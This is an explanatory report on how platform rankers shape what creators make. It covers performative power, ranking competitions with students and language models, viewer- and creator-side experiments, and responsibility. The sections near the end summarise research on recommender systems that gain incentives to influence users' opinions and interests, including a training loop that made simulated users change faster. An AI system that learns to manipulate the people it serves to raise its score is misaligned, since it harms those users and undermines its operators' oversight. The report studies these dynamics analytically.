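Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much a firm can change the people who use its platform. Performative power is the largest average change in participants' data that the firm could cause by deploying a different algorithm:

P = max over f in F of the average over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here U is the set of participants and F is the set of algorithms the firm could deploy. Participant u's data are z(u) now and would be z_f(u) under algorithm f. dist measures how far apart z(u) and z_f(u) are, and E takes the expected value because people's responses are partly random.

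This measure can be applied to creators by using data that describe what they make. Suppose a platform has ten creators, the data are the typical length of each one's videos, and the platform could switch to either of two new algorithms. Under the first, every creator would make videos one minute longer. Under the second, three creators would make videos ten minutes longer and the rest would change nothing. The average changes are one minute and three minutes, so the platform's performative power is three minutes, the larger of the two.

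A single measured change gives only a lower bound on performative power. If the platform deploys the first algorithm, a researcher can measure the one-minute change and conclude that performative power is at least one minute. The true figure could be larger, because nobody has observed what creators would do under the second algorithm.

The field experiments on creators don't provide even this bound directly, because they favoured some creators over others, while performative power concerns a change of algorithm for everyone. Hardt and colleagues face a similar problem in their proposed method for viewers, which uses the effect of swapping the first and second items on a page. To extend the result to a whole population, they must assume that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what another consumes.

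The measure also depends on which people, features and algorithms a researcher includes. A platform might have a lot of power over the length of videos and little over the political opinions in them. Hardt and colleagues suggest choosing a distance that suits the purpose of the study. A researcher studying the burden on creators could base it on how hard the change is to make, and one studying the effect on viewers could base it on harm to them.

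Estimating performative power doesn't require knowing the firm's objective or whether the firm achieves it, so the measure also captures unintended influence. However, it covers only one change of algorithm at one point in time, so it can understate what a platform might bring about through a series of changes, each starting from the pool that the previous one left.

### Competitions to come first

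On a real platform, researchers can rarely tell which changes in content come from the ranking. They have more control in a ranking competition, where people write short texts and try to rank first for a search query. After each round, the writers see how all the texts ranked and revise their own.

For *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (2017), Raifer, Raiber and colleagues held such competitions with 52 students and 31 queries. Usually five students competed for each query over eight rounds. They didn't know the ranking formula, and a high rank counted towards their course grade. Losing students gradually made their texts more like those of earlier winners, for example in how many of the query's words they included.

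Copying the winner is sensible for someone who knows little about the formula. Suppose texts differ only in how heavily they use the query words, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score rises up to some best level and then falls. If a text at 0.3 loses to one at 0.6, the best level must be above 0.3, so the loser should move up. Because changes take effort, moving towards the winner is also safer than moving past it, and the winner has no reason to move. Raifer and colleagues prove that this behaviour is an equilibrium if each writer tries to minimise how much they could regret their choice after learning the formula.

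If losers copy whatever comes first, a ranker can influence what they write by choosing what comes first. Goren, Tennenholtz and two co-authors (2021) tested this in *Driving the Herd* with 240 five-round competitions among 100 students. Without telling the students, they tried to move the students' texts in directions chosen beforehand. In most competitions, they wrote a text with the desired feature and placed it first in every round, whatever its score. In 60 others, they planted no text and instead changed the scoring rule to favour one sub-topic. The remaining 30 competitions had no intervention.

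One query was "barbados", and the students started from a text about the island's geography and history. To push them towards a sub-topic, the researchers planted a text about the flag in one competition and a text about tourist activities in another. To make texts irrelevant to someone looking for the island's history, they planted a text about pirates. For the other two targets, they planted a two-sentence text and one that used "Bimshire" instead of "Barbados" throughout.

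| Target | Method | What happened to the students' texts |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen sub-topic | Planted text | They became more like the planted text, and raters found them more relevant to the chosen sub-topic than to another one |
| A chosen sub-topic | Biased scoring rule | Their wording moved towards the chosen sub-topic, but raters found no significant difference in relevance between the two |
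| Irrelevance | Planted text | Relevance fell sharply |
| Short texts | Planted text, about 30 words on average | They got much shorter over four rounds, then slightly longer in the fifth |
| Fewer query words | Planted text | Query words became rarer in the first few rounds, then more common again |

The result for query words is surprising because the students were taking a course on search and knew that query words normally help a text rank. They apparently gave more weight to what they saw at the top of the ranking. But the rule that ranked the other texts still rewarded query words, so some students who removed them dropped in the ranking. This probably explains why the words came back. A planted example may therefore have a lasting effect only if people who imitate it do well.

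Planting a text goes beyond ranking because the researchers added an item to the pool. A ranker could have the same effect only if somebody had already written a similar text. Goren and Tennenholtz worry that publishers could exploit this effect by getting a text with a desired feature to the top and letting others copy it.

The biased scoring rule is a more direct test of the fixed-pool argument because it only reordered what people had written. The students' vocabulary shifted towards the chosen sub-topic even more than it did with planted texts. This result is less clear, though, because the researchers' measure of vocabulary resembles the rule that scored the texts. Students may have learned which words scored well without writing much that a reader would see as about the sub-topic.

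Only two students took part in each competition. The other texts came from earlier competitions, although the students didn't know this. Texts were limited to 150 words, and students competed for a course bonus, so they had little reason to care what their texts said. A YouTuber with a style, an audience and a week's work in each video would presumably change less in response to a ranking. The students also had only five rounds, while a creator may respond to a ranking for years.

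*Search results diversification in competitive search* (Mordo, Reinman and colleagues, 2025) reports another student experiment, which compared a ranking based only on relevance with one that also marked down texts resembling those ranked above them. Under the second rule, students copied winners less and their texts differed more from each other. A possible explanation from the researchers' theory is that some writers stop competing for first place and aim for second with something different.

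### Competitions between language models

In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) later replaced the students with small open language models, running competitions of 30 games with 30 rounds each. The models were given past rankings and revised their texts to improve them. Like the students, they copied winners, and their texts were less varied than the students'. In one competition, only about half of the five texts in a game were still distinct by the end. Some of this sameness is unsurprising because the writers in each game were copies of a single model with different personas, such as an English teacher and a professional editor.

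The choice of language model affected how the competitions developed more than the choice of ranker did. On a platform where most creators used the same few AI tools, those tools might influence the pool more than a change in ranking would. However, the three rankers in the experiment all scored texts by how well they matched the query. A ranker that rewarded something else, such as outrage, might have made a larger difference.

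These models responded to rankings only through instructions in their prompts. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on pairs of texts, one that had ranked first and one that had ranked last, to make them more likely to produce texts like the first. The training included no scores or description of what the ranker valued. In games with five writers, where each would win 20% of rounds by chance, the best trained model won 60% against other models and 75% against untrained copies of itself.

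So the order of a list can contain enough information to change how a writer writes. The model's opponents also affected what it learned from a competition. When the researchers trained it on rankings of texts written without competition, it won only 29% of rounds against other models. The version trained on simulated games, in which writers kept responding to each other, was more successful.

### What limits a ranker's reach

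Creators' skills and costs set the most obvious limit. Hardt and colleagues model people who change what they do only if the reward is worth it. Applied to recommendations, suppose that being recommended is worth γ to a creator and the best alternative is worth β. The creator will spend at most γ − β on meeting the platform's standard. If L is the largest change that one unit of spending can produce, performative power can't exceed

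2L(γ − β)

Suppose a creator would naturally make 20-minute videos, and each minute longer or shorter costs the equivalent of $20 a month. Recommendations are worth $500 a month to this creator, who could earn $400 elsewhere. The creator will therefore spend up to $100 a month on changing the length, and accept anything from 15 to 25 minutes. If an earlier algorithm has already pushed the videos to 25 minutes, a new one could bring them down to 15. That is a change of ten minutes, twice the most the creator would move from the natural length. Cheaper production would let the platform change the videos more. If new tools halved the cost per minute, the acceptable range would widen to between 10 and 30 minutes.

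Making a certain kind of content can cause discomfort as well as cost money. A political party that dislikes attacking its opponents needs a larger gain in exposure before it will do so, and some creators won't post certain things whatever they would gain.

A single rule can't get every creator to change as much as they would be willing to. If a platform recommends only videos of at least 22 minutes, the creator in the example will add two minutes, but creators who already make 30-minute videos will change nothing, and those who make three-minute videos won't bother. Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm reaches the maximum in their model if it can tailor its decisions to each individual, because it can then ask each person for the largest change they would accept.

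Competition between platforms can reduce a ranker's reach much further. In Hardt and colleagues' model of two firms that offer the same service, neither has any performative power at equilibrium, because people go to whichever firm demands less of them. The result depends on people being able to switch freely, and a YouTuber can't take a million subscribers to another platform. Competition may also do little to protect variety if all the platforms reward the same thing. Hardt and colleagues note that firms with little power individually could still shift people's behaviour substantially if they colluded. Platforms that independently choose similar ranking objectives might have a similar effect.

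Audience demand can be so uneven that no ranking rule gets publishers to cover the less popular topic. In one of Ben Basat and colleagues' games, two publishers each write about one topic, and a publisher gains only when its page comes first for a search on that topic. Suppose 80% of searches are about football and 20% about chess. If both publishers write about football, each comes first in half of those searches and gets 40% of the total. A publisher who switched to chess would get at most 20%. No ordering of relevant pages can make the switch worthwhile, so people who search for chess find nothing. A platform could make it worthwhile by also showing the chess page to football fans, like the unwanted views in Chen and colleagues' model, but this would annoy them.

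Creators also need to be able to work out what the ranking rewards. The students and language models were shown every competing text and its exact rank, far more than creators see on a real platform. Frequent changes to the ranking make learning harder still. When Mordo and colleagues tested their best model under three rankers it hadn't trained on, its win rate fell from 60% to between 27% and 29%. A version trained on a different ranker won between 44% and 58% under rankers that were new to it, so training on some rankers transfers better than training on others.

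The law prevents some outcomes no matter what the ranking rewards. For example, a platform can't build a lasting genre out of pirated films if rights holders can have them removed. But most of the changes described in this report, such as longer videos, angrier posts or fewer explainers, are legal.

### Creators are free to choose

Nobody forces creators to follow a ranking. They see what attracts an audience and decide whether to make it, just as a baker decides whether to make more rye bread when customers ask for it. On this view, saying that a ranker brings about the content is misleading, because creators are responsible for their own decisions.

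Creators make their own decisions, but a platform can influence those decisions in predictable ways. *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation* (2026) describes a video platform whose creators independently decide what to make and when. The platform ran a large randomised experiment on creators who had posted on fewer than three days in the previous four weeks, to find the most cost-effective level of reward for getting them to produce more. The experiment only made sense if incentives can affect what creators freely choose to do.

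The students in the ranking competitions were also free to leave at any time, submit the same text in every round, or not take part at all and still get full marks for the course. Their texts still moved towards targets that nobody had told them about. A claim about a ranker's reach is about what would have existed under a different ranking, so it can be true even if every creator acted willingly.

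The comparison with a market also depends on how much power the platform has. In a town with many customers, bakers respond to overall demand, and no single customer can decide what they make. If one supermarket buys most of the town's bread, its preferences matter far more, although the bakers can still refuse. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, draw a similar parallel with economists' distinction between price takers, who must accept market conditions, and price makers, who can change them. A platform with no performative power can only adapt to what people already do, while one with a lot of power can gain by changing what they do.

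Creators seldom know how much each factor counts in the ranking, whereas a baker knows what the supermarket pays for each loaf. Creators' choices about what to make are still free, but because they are poorly informed, they are weaker evidence that the audience wanted the resulting content.

The objection is stronger as a claim about blame. A person who posts a cruel video to get views is responsible for it, even if a different ranking would have given them no reason to make it. The platform can share the responsibility if it could have foreseen the effect. Creators' freedom also limits the ranker's influence, since those with good alternatives can ignore a ranking they dislike.

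### Reach without precise control

A platform can strongly influence what creators make without being able to choose the result. Facebook's 2018 formula was supposed to encourage friendly interaction, but party teams said it led them to post more attacks. Goren and Tennenholtz's competitions had a milder side effect. The researchers planted texts to make students' writing less relevant, and these happened to be shorter than the starting texts, averaging about 119 words compared with 133. The students' writing became less relevant, as intended, but it also became shorter, which the researchers had not been aiming for.

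Performative power doesn't distinguish between influence and control, because it measures how far people move but not in which direction. If one algorithm led all creators to lengthen their videos by three minutes, and another led half to lengthen theirs by three minutes and half to shorten theirs by three, both would produce an average change of three minutes, but only the first would help a platform that wanted longer videos.

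A platform can choose a result only if it can predict how creators would respond to a ranking it hasn't tried. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that data collected under one algorithm generally can't show how well another would perform once people had adapted to it. The platform can run experiments or build a model of creators' behaviour, but a short test will miss slow changes, and a model may leave out the reason people post.

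The pool may also never settle. Reinman and colleagues found this for two ways of diversifying search results when publishers know how the ranking works. Mordo and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists under a related method, but they assumed that publishers don't know the formula and care only about limiting their regret. Whether the pool settles can therefore depend on what publishers know and want, which a search engine only partly controls. If it doesn't, the ranking keeps changing what publishers write, but the search engine can't keep a chosen set of pages in place.

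## Is the effect on creators something the system aims at?

A ranking can have a large effect on creators that nobody wanted, as political parties' complaints about Facebook's 2018 formula suggest. Effects on creators come about in different ways:

- A by-product plays no part in the choice of ranker. Engineers pick a ranker because viewers click more, and creators then change what they make. The engineers would have picked the same ranker if creators had changed in some other way.
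- A found effect comes from an optimizer, a process that searches for settings that score well on an objective. Some settings score well because of how creators respond to them, so the optimizer keeps those settings. Nobody needs to know why they work.
- Deliberate steering happens when people choose a ranker because they expect creators to respond in a particular way.

The content pool can end up the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how the platform chose its ranker and whether it would have chosen differently if creators had responded differently.

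### Fitting the past and choosing the future

Engineers usually fit a model to data that already exist. Hardt and colleagues contrast this with choosing a model for the data it will cause. Let R(φ, θ) be the average error of model θ on the data that people produce while the platform uses model φ. If the platform replaces φ with θ, its error after people have responded is

R(θ, θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

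The first term on the right is the new model's error on today's data. The bracketed term is the change in that error once people respond to the new model.

Suppose two new models predict which videos people will click. On today's data, model A is wrong 10% of the time and model B 12%. But B favours channels that make the same kind of video every week, so creators become more consistent and their audiences easier to predict. Six months after launch, B would be wrong only 7% of the time, while A would still be wrong 10%. An engineer who fits models to past data would choose A, but one who compares results after creators have responded would choose B. Hardt and colleagues call the second approach steering even if nobody knows why B did better, so their term covers effects discovered by comparing results as well as those that were intended.

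They also prove a limit on what a platform can gain this way. A model fitted to past data does worse than the best possible choice by at most

4LP

where P is performative power and L is the most that the error can change when the data move by one unit. The proof twice swaps the data from one model for the data from another. Each set of data is within P of today's, so any two sets are at most 2P apart, and two swaps make 4P. If P is 1 unit and L is 0.5 percentage points, steering can reduce the error by at most 2 points. A low limit means that a platform has little reason to steer. A high one doesn't show that it does.

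### Retraining can settle in the wrong place

Regular retraining does adjust a ranker to what creators have started making, but each round takes the current pool as given. Suppose a platform can favour either short or long videos, and creators adapt to whichever it favours. The table gives the average minutes each user watches per day:

| | Pool that creators make when short videos are favoured | Pool that creators make when long videos are favoured |
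|---|---|---|
| Ranker that favours short videos | 60 | 55 |
| Ranker that favours long videos | 50 | 70 |

A platform that starts by favouring short videos has the pool of videos in the left-hand column. With that pool, switching to favour long videos would cut viewing from 60 minutes to 50, so retraining leaves the ranker unchanged. The platform never discovers that viewing would reach 70 minutes once creators had adapted to the switch.

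Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model stable if it is the best choice for the data it produces. Both rankers in the table are stable, but only the one that favours long videos is best overall. At a stable point, the platform never gets a reason from new data to change its model, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers.

A theorem in the same paper gives a condition under which repeated retraining approaches a single stable point. The condition is that εβ/γ is below 1, where ε is how far the data move for a given change in the model's settings, β is how strongly the slope of the error depends on the data, and γ is how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point. Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that number is 0.5, four rounds remove at least 93.75% of the distance. If people respond too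 strongly for the condition to hold, retraining may never settle.

The basic theory assumes that a given model always leads to the same data, whichever model the platform used before. Creators don't always behave that way. In the example of the explainer and the provocation, restoring the old weights did not immediately restore the old pool.

Retraining can move a platform a long way towards one kind of content without any step that compares what creators would make under different rankers. In that case, the effect on creators is a by-product, even if the ranker and the content fit each other so well that the result looks planned.

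### Why tests on viewers miss creators

Before launching a new ranker, a platform usually runs an A/B test, in which some randomly chosen viewers get the new ranker and the others keep the old one. Both groups watch videos from the same creators, so any change in the pool of videos affects both groups and doesn't show up in the comparison. In *Creator-Side Recommender System*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Kuaishou, say this is why such tests can't measure effects on creators there.

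Suppose a new ranker increases viewing by 2% on today's pool, but would make the pool worth 3% less to viewers after six months. A two-week test on a few viewers reports +2%, because creators have hardly noticed the change. The platform launches the ranker to everyone, and six months later viewing is

1.02 × 0.97 ≈ 0.99

times its original level, a fall of about 1%.

A longer and larger test wouldn't help. If half of all viewers had the new ranker for six months, the pool might lose 1.5% of its value. Taking the original level of viewing as 100, the group with the new ranker would be at 100.5 and the other group at 98.5, so the new ranker would still lead by 2%. Somebody might notice that both groups watched less than expected, but the season or a rival app could also explain that.

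Viewer tests can also underestimate a good ranker. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the bias of a test as the effect it measures minus the effect of a full launch. They describe a new thumbnail format that Roblox, the games platform where they work, introduced to different groups of users in two phases. Tests before each launch found no significant effect, but analyses afterwards found an improvement. Creators may have redesigned their thumbnails to suit the new format, or items that looked good in it may have gained exposure and then engagement, which brought them more exposure. Zheng and Zhao don't separate these explanations or give figures, so the case is suggestive at best.

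They expect tests to favour the existing ranker in most cases, because creators have already adapted to it. But which ranker a test favours depends on whether creators' responses make the pool better or worse for viewers. In the example above, the test favoured the new ranker.

Hardt and colleagues list A/B testing among the ways a platform can steer people. This makes sense for viewers, because their responses affect the result of the test. A platform that chooses rankers only by testing them on viewers doesn't select them for their effects on creators, because those effects can't change which ranker wins.

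### Testing on creators instead

A platform can randomly divide creators instead of viewers, but then the two groups compete for the same attention. Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, ran such an experiment on Weixin Channels, a large Chinese short-video platform, to test a new algorithm for promoted videos. The new algorithm applied to half of the videos, which received 56% of the exposure, or 27% more than the other half. This advantage would disappear if the new algorithm applied to every video.

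The two groups of videos also reached different kinds of viewers, which distorted the comparison further. On one outcome, the usual method showed a significant benefit even though the true effect was significantly negative. Zhan and colleagues knew the true effect because they had also split the platform into three separate markets, each with its own viewers and creators. One market used only the new algorithm, another used only the old one, and the ordinary experiment ran in the third.

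Separate markets solve the problem of competition, but they leave each viewer fewer videos to choose from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured the effect at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, by splitting the market without changing the ranking. Reducing the share of creators whose content could reach a group of viewers from 70% to 10% cut the time those viewers spent on new content from unfamiliar accounts by 12.3%. The effect on the whole feed was roughly a tenth as large.

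It might seem that a tenth of a huge platform would still offer plenty of good videos. But if exceptionally good matches are rare and much better than the rest, Shen and colleagues' model implies that a viewer who has access to a fraction p of the pool loses a share

1 − p^(1/α)

of the value of the best match, where a lower α means that exceptional matches stand out more. With p at 0.1 and α at 10, the loss is 21%, however large the platform is. If match quality has a ceiling that many videos come close to, the loss shrinks as the platform grows.

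Zhan and colleagues developed a method that needs fewer resources. It estimates how the algorithm divides exposure and predicts what would happen if every creator had the new version. Its results were close to those from the separate markets. However, it assumes the existing videos stay the same, so it leaves out long-run changes in what creators make. Measuring those changes would require separate markets that last long enough for creators to adapt, and few platforms have much reason to run such an experiment.

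### When could optimisation find the channel?

An optimizer can select for an effect on creators only if that effect changes its score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses this with causal diagrams. In its example, a recommender chooses posts to get clicks, and the posts can also change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. Because this creates a causal path from the recommender's choice through the user's opinions to its objective, the system may have an incentive to influence those opinions. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible only if there is such a path. An effect that doesn't feed into the objective is a side effect, even if every optimal choice would cause it.

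Everitt and colleagues write about users, but the same analysis applies to creators:

ranking → what creators make → viewers' later reactions

In the diagram, the path through creators reaches the objective if the objective is total viewing over the next year, but not if it counts only reactions to today's feed. In the first case, the system could score better by changing what creators make. The diagram doesn't show how strong this incentive is or whether the system would learn to act on it during training.

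*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when training reveals such incentives to a system. In its terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the system learns as though the incentive weren't there. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive, although the system may still fail to act on it.

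In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now but gains an extra point in the next round. The researchers trained it to maximize only its score in the current round, and with ordinary training it learned to defect. They then added an outer loop that trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. The programs often learned to cooperate, although nobody had changed the reward. Programs that happened to cooperate earned more over time, so the outer loop kept them.

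Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed users' interests and drove some users away. Adding the outer loop improved the recommender's accuracy sooner, but it also made users change faster. The simulation shows that a training method can increase the change in users without any new objective. It can't show how much change a real recommender causes, because its design guaranteed some change.

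Companies also have an outer loop when they try several rankers and keep the one that does best. But if all the rankers draw on the same pool of videos, one that leads creators to make better videos helps its rivals just as much and gains no advantage. Krueger and colleagues create a similar situation on purpose with "context swapping", which moves programs between copies of an environment so that others benefit from what each one has done. This largely hid the incentive in their simple tests but didn't work in the news simulation.

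When rankers share a pool of creators, it should be hard for an outer loop to select them for their effect on creators. Separate pools would make this easier. Suppose a company uses different rankers in two countries with different languages and few creators in common, then adopts whichever ranker had more viewing after a year. That ranker may have won because of what creators made in response to it, even if nobody at the company thought about creators.

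Reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the rewards that follow its actions, could in principle learn how recommendations affect creators within a single market. But the effect is very hard to detect if the system learns from each viewer's history separately. Showing a video to one of a creator's 10,000 viewers has very little influence on the creator's next decision, and any improvement in the next video benefits all 10,000. A system that treated the whole platform as one environment would avoid this problem, but if its objective were viewing over a year, it would get only one result a year to learn from.

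Staff who track creators' activity can design a recommender to increase it, without relying on an optimizer to discover how recommendations affect that activity. At Kuaishou, Chen and colleagues built a system called DualRec that looks for suitable viewers for each new video, with the stated aim of making creators more satisfied and active. It gives more weight to likes and comments, which creators can see, and less to watch time, which they can't. In a 21-day test with separate groups of viewers and creators, the number of creators posting each day gradually rose, ending 2.9% above the baseline.

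DualRec is designed to influence how much people post. Chen and colleagues did not choose it for its effect on subject or tone, so any such effect would be a by-product. If some kinds of video attract more likes and comments, the people who make them may get more encouragement than other creators.

### The sleep reminder that kept people awake

A ranking change can have the opposite effect from the one its designers announced. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform in which 28 celebrities recorded videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

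During the campaign, these users spent 14.75% more time on the app at night than the control group and 2.18% more time overall. Eight weeks later, their night-time use was still 3.6% higher, but the increase in total use had faded.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had shown some users too little celebrity content and so had little evidence that they liked it. The reminders provided that evidence, and the recommender adjusted its later choices. Feeds shifted towards celebrity videos and subjects that tended to appear alongside them, including games and sport. Viewing of livestreams, which the feed's ranking did not control, did not change.

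This explanation is plausible, but the researchers infer it from people's feeds and viewing, not from the model itself. The changes in the feeds were also small, with celebrity videos going from 2.03% of recommendations to about 2.06% during the campaign. Yet the estimates imply that night-time use nearly doubled among people who were shown a reminder because of the boost, a surprisingly large response to a video of under thirty seconds. Some users may have got into the habit of staying up, and the recommender may then have adapted to what they watched at night.

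If Luo and colleagues are right, this effect on viewers arose because the platform's training process kept changes that increased engagement, although the campaign's public purpose was to reduce night-time use. The experiment didn't measure what creators did. People who make games videos may have gained some exposure and posted more, but the recommender would have been responding to viewers' tastes, not selecting for more games videos.

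### Is such a system partly an agent?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a paper led by researchers at DeepMind, defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A recommender can meet this definition for one kind of effect but not another. If viewers started to skip videos with lurid thumbnails, retraining would lower those videos' scores, so the recommender and its training process together behave somewhat like an agent that pursues clicks.

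Creators' responses are different, because the platform's choice of ranker doesn't depend on how creators would respond to a different one. In the table of short and long videos, suppose that favouring long videos would eventually produce 10 minutes of viewing instead of 70. A platform that started with short videos would still retrain its way to the same ranker, because it never tries the alternative. It therefore can't be pursuing any particular response from creators. It may still influence them widely, but that influence isn't the pursuit of a goal unless the ranker is selected for its effects on them.

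The answer changes if the company tries each ranker for a year in a separate country and keeps the better one. It would then choose long videos if they led to 70 minutes of viewing, and short videos if long ones led to only 10. Which ranker it keeps depends on how creators respond, although each ranker still only sorts posts. With DualRec, the people at Kuaishou aim to influence creators and use the ranker to do it.

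Whether the system aims at the effect matters to anyone who wants to change the outcome, though it may make no difference to a creator who has had to give up making explainers. If the effect is a by-product, the platform can change the ranking and nothing will work to restore the effect, although creators may be slow to return. If an optimizer has learned to produce the effect because it raises its score, it may find another way to reach the same score, so the platform may have to change the objective or the period over which it counts results. If people are steering creators deliberately, the question is whether their purpose is acceptable and whether creators should know about it.

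### Responsibility for effects nobody planned

A company can be responsible for an effect it didn't aim at, just as a paint factory is responsible for polluting a river. The case for responsibility is strongest once the company knows about the effect. After Facebook's own researchers had reported the political parties' complaints, the company could no longer treat the possible effect on political posts as a surprise. A platform that tests only how changes affect viewers may know less about its effects on creators, but it has chosen tests that can't reveal them.

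Companies can reasonably reply that they can't foresee everything creators will do. That is a reason to judge an unexpected effect less harshly than a planned one, but it doesn't excuse companies from looking for such effects. Regulators and researchers could look too, by measuring performative power instead of trying to prove what a company intended.

The absence of an aim is not a safeguard. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing an incentive for a behaviour doesn't prevent it from happening by accident. A ranker with no incentive to drive out people who make explainers could still do so, since it has no incentive to keep them either.
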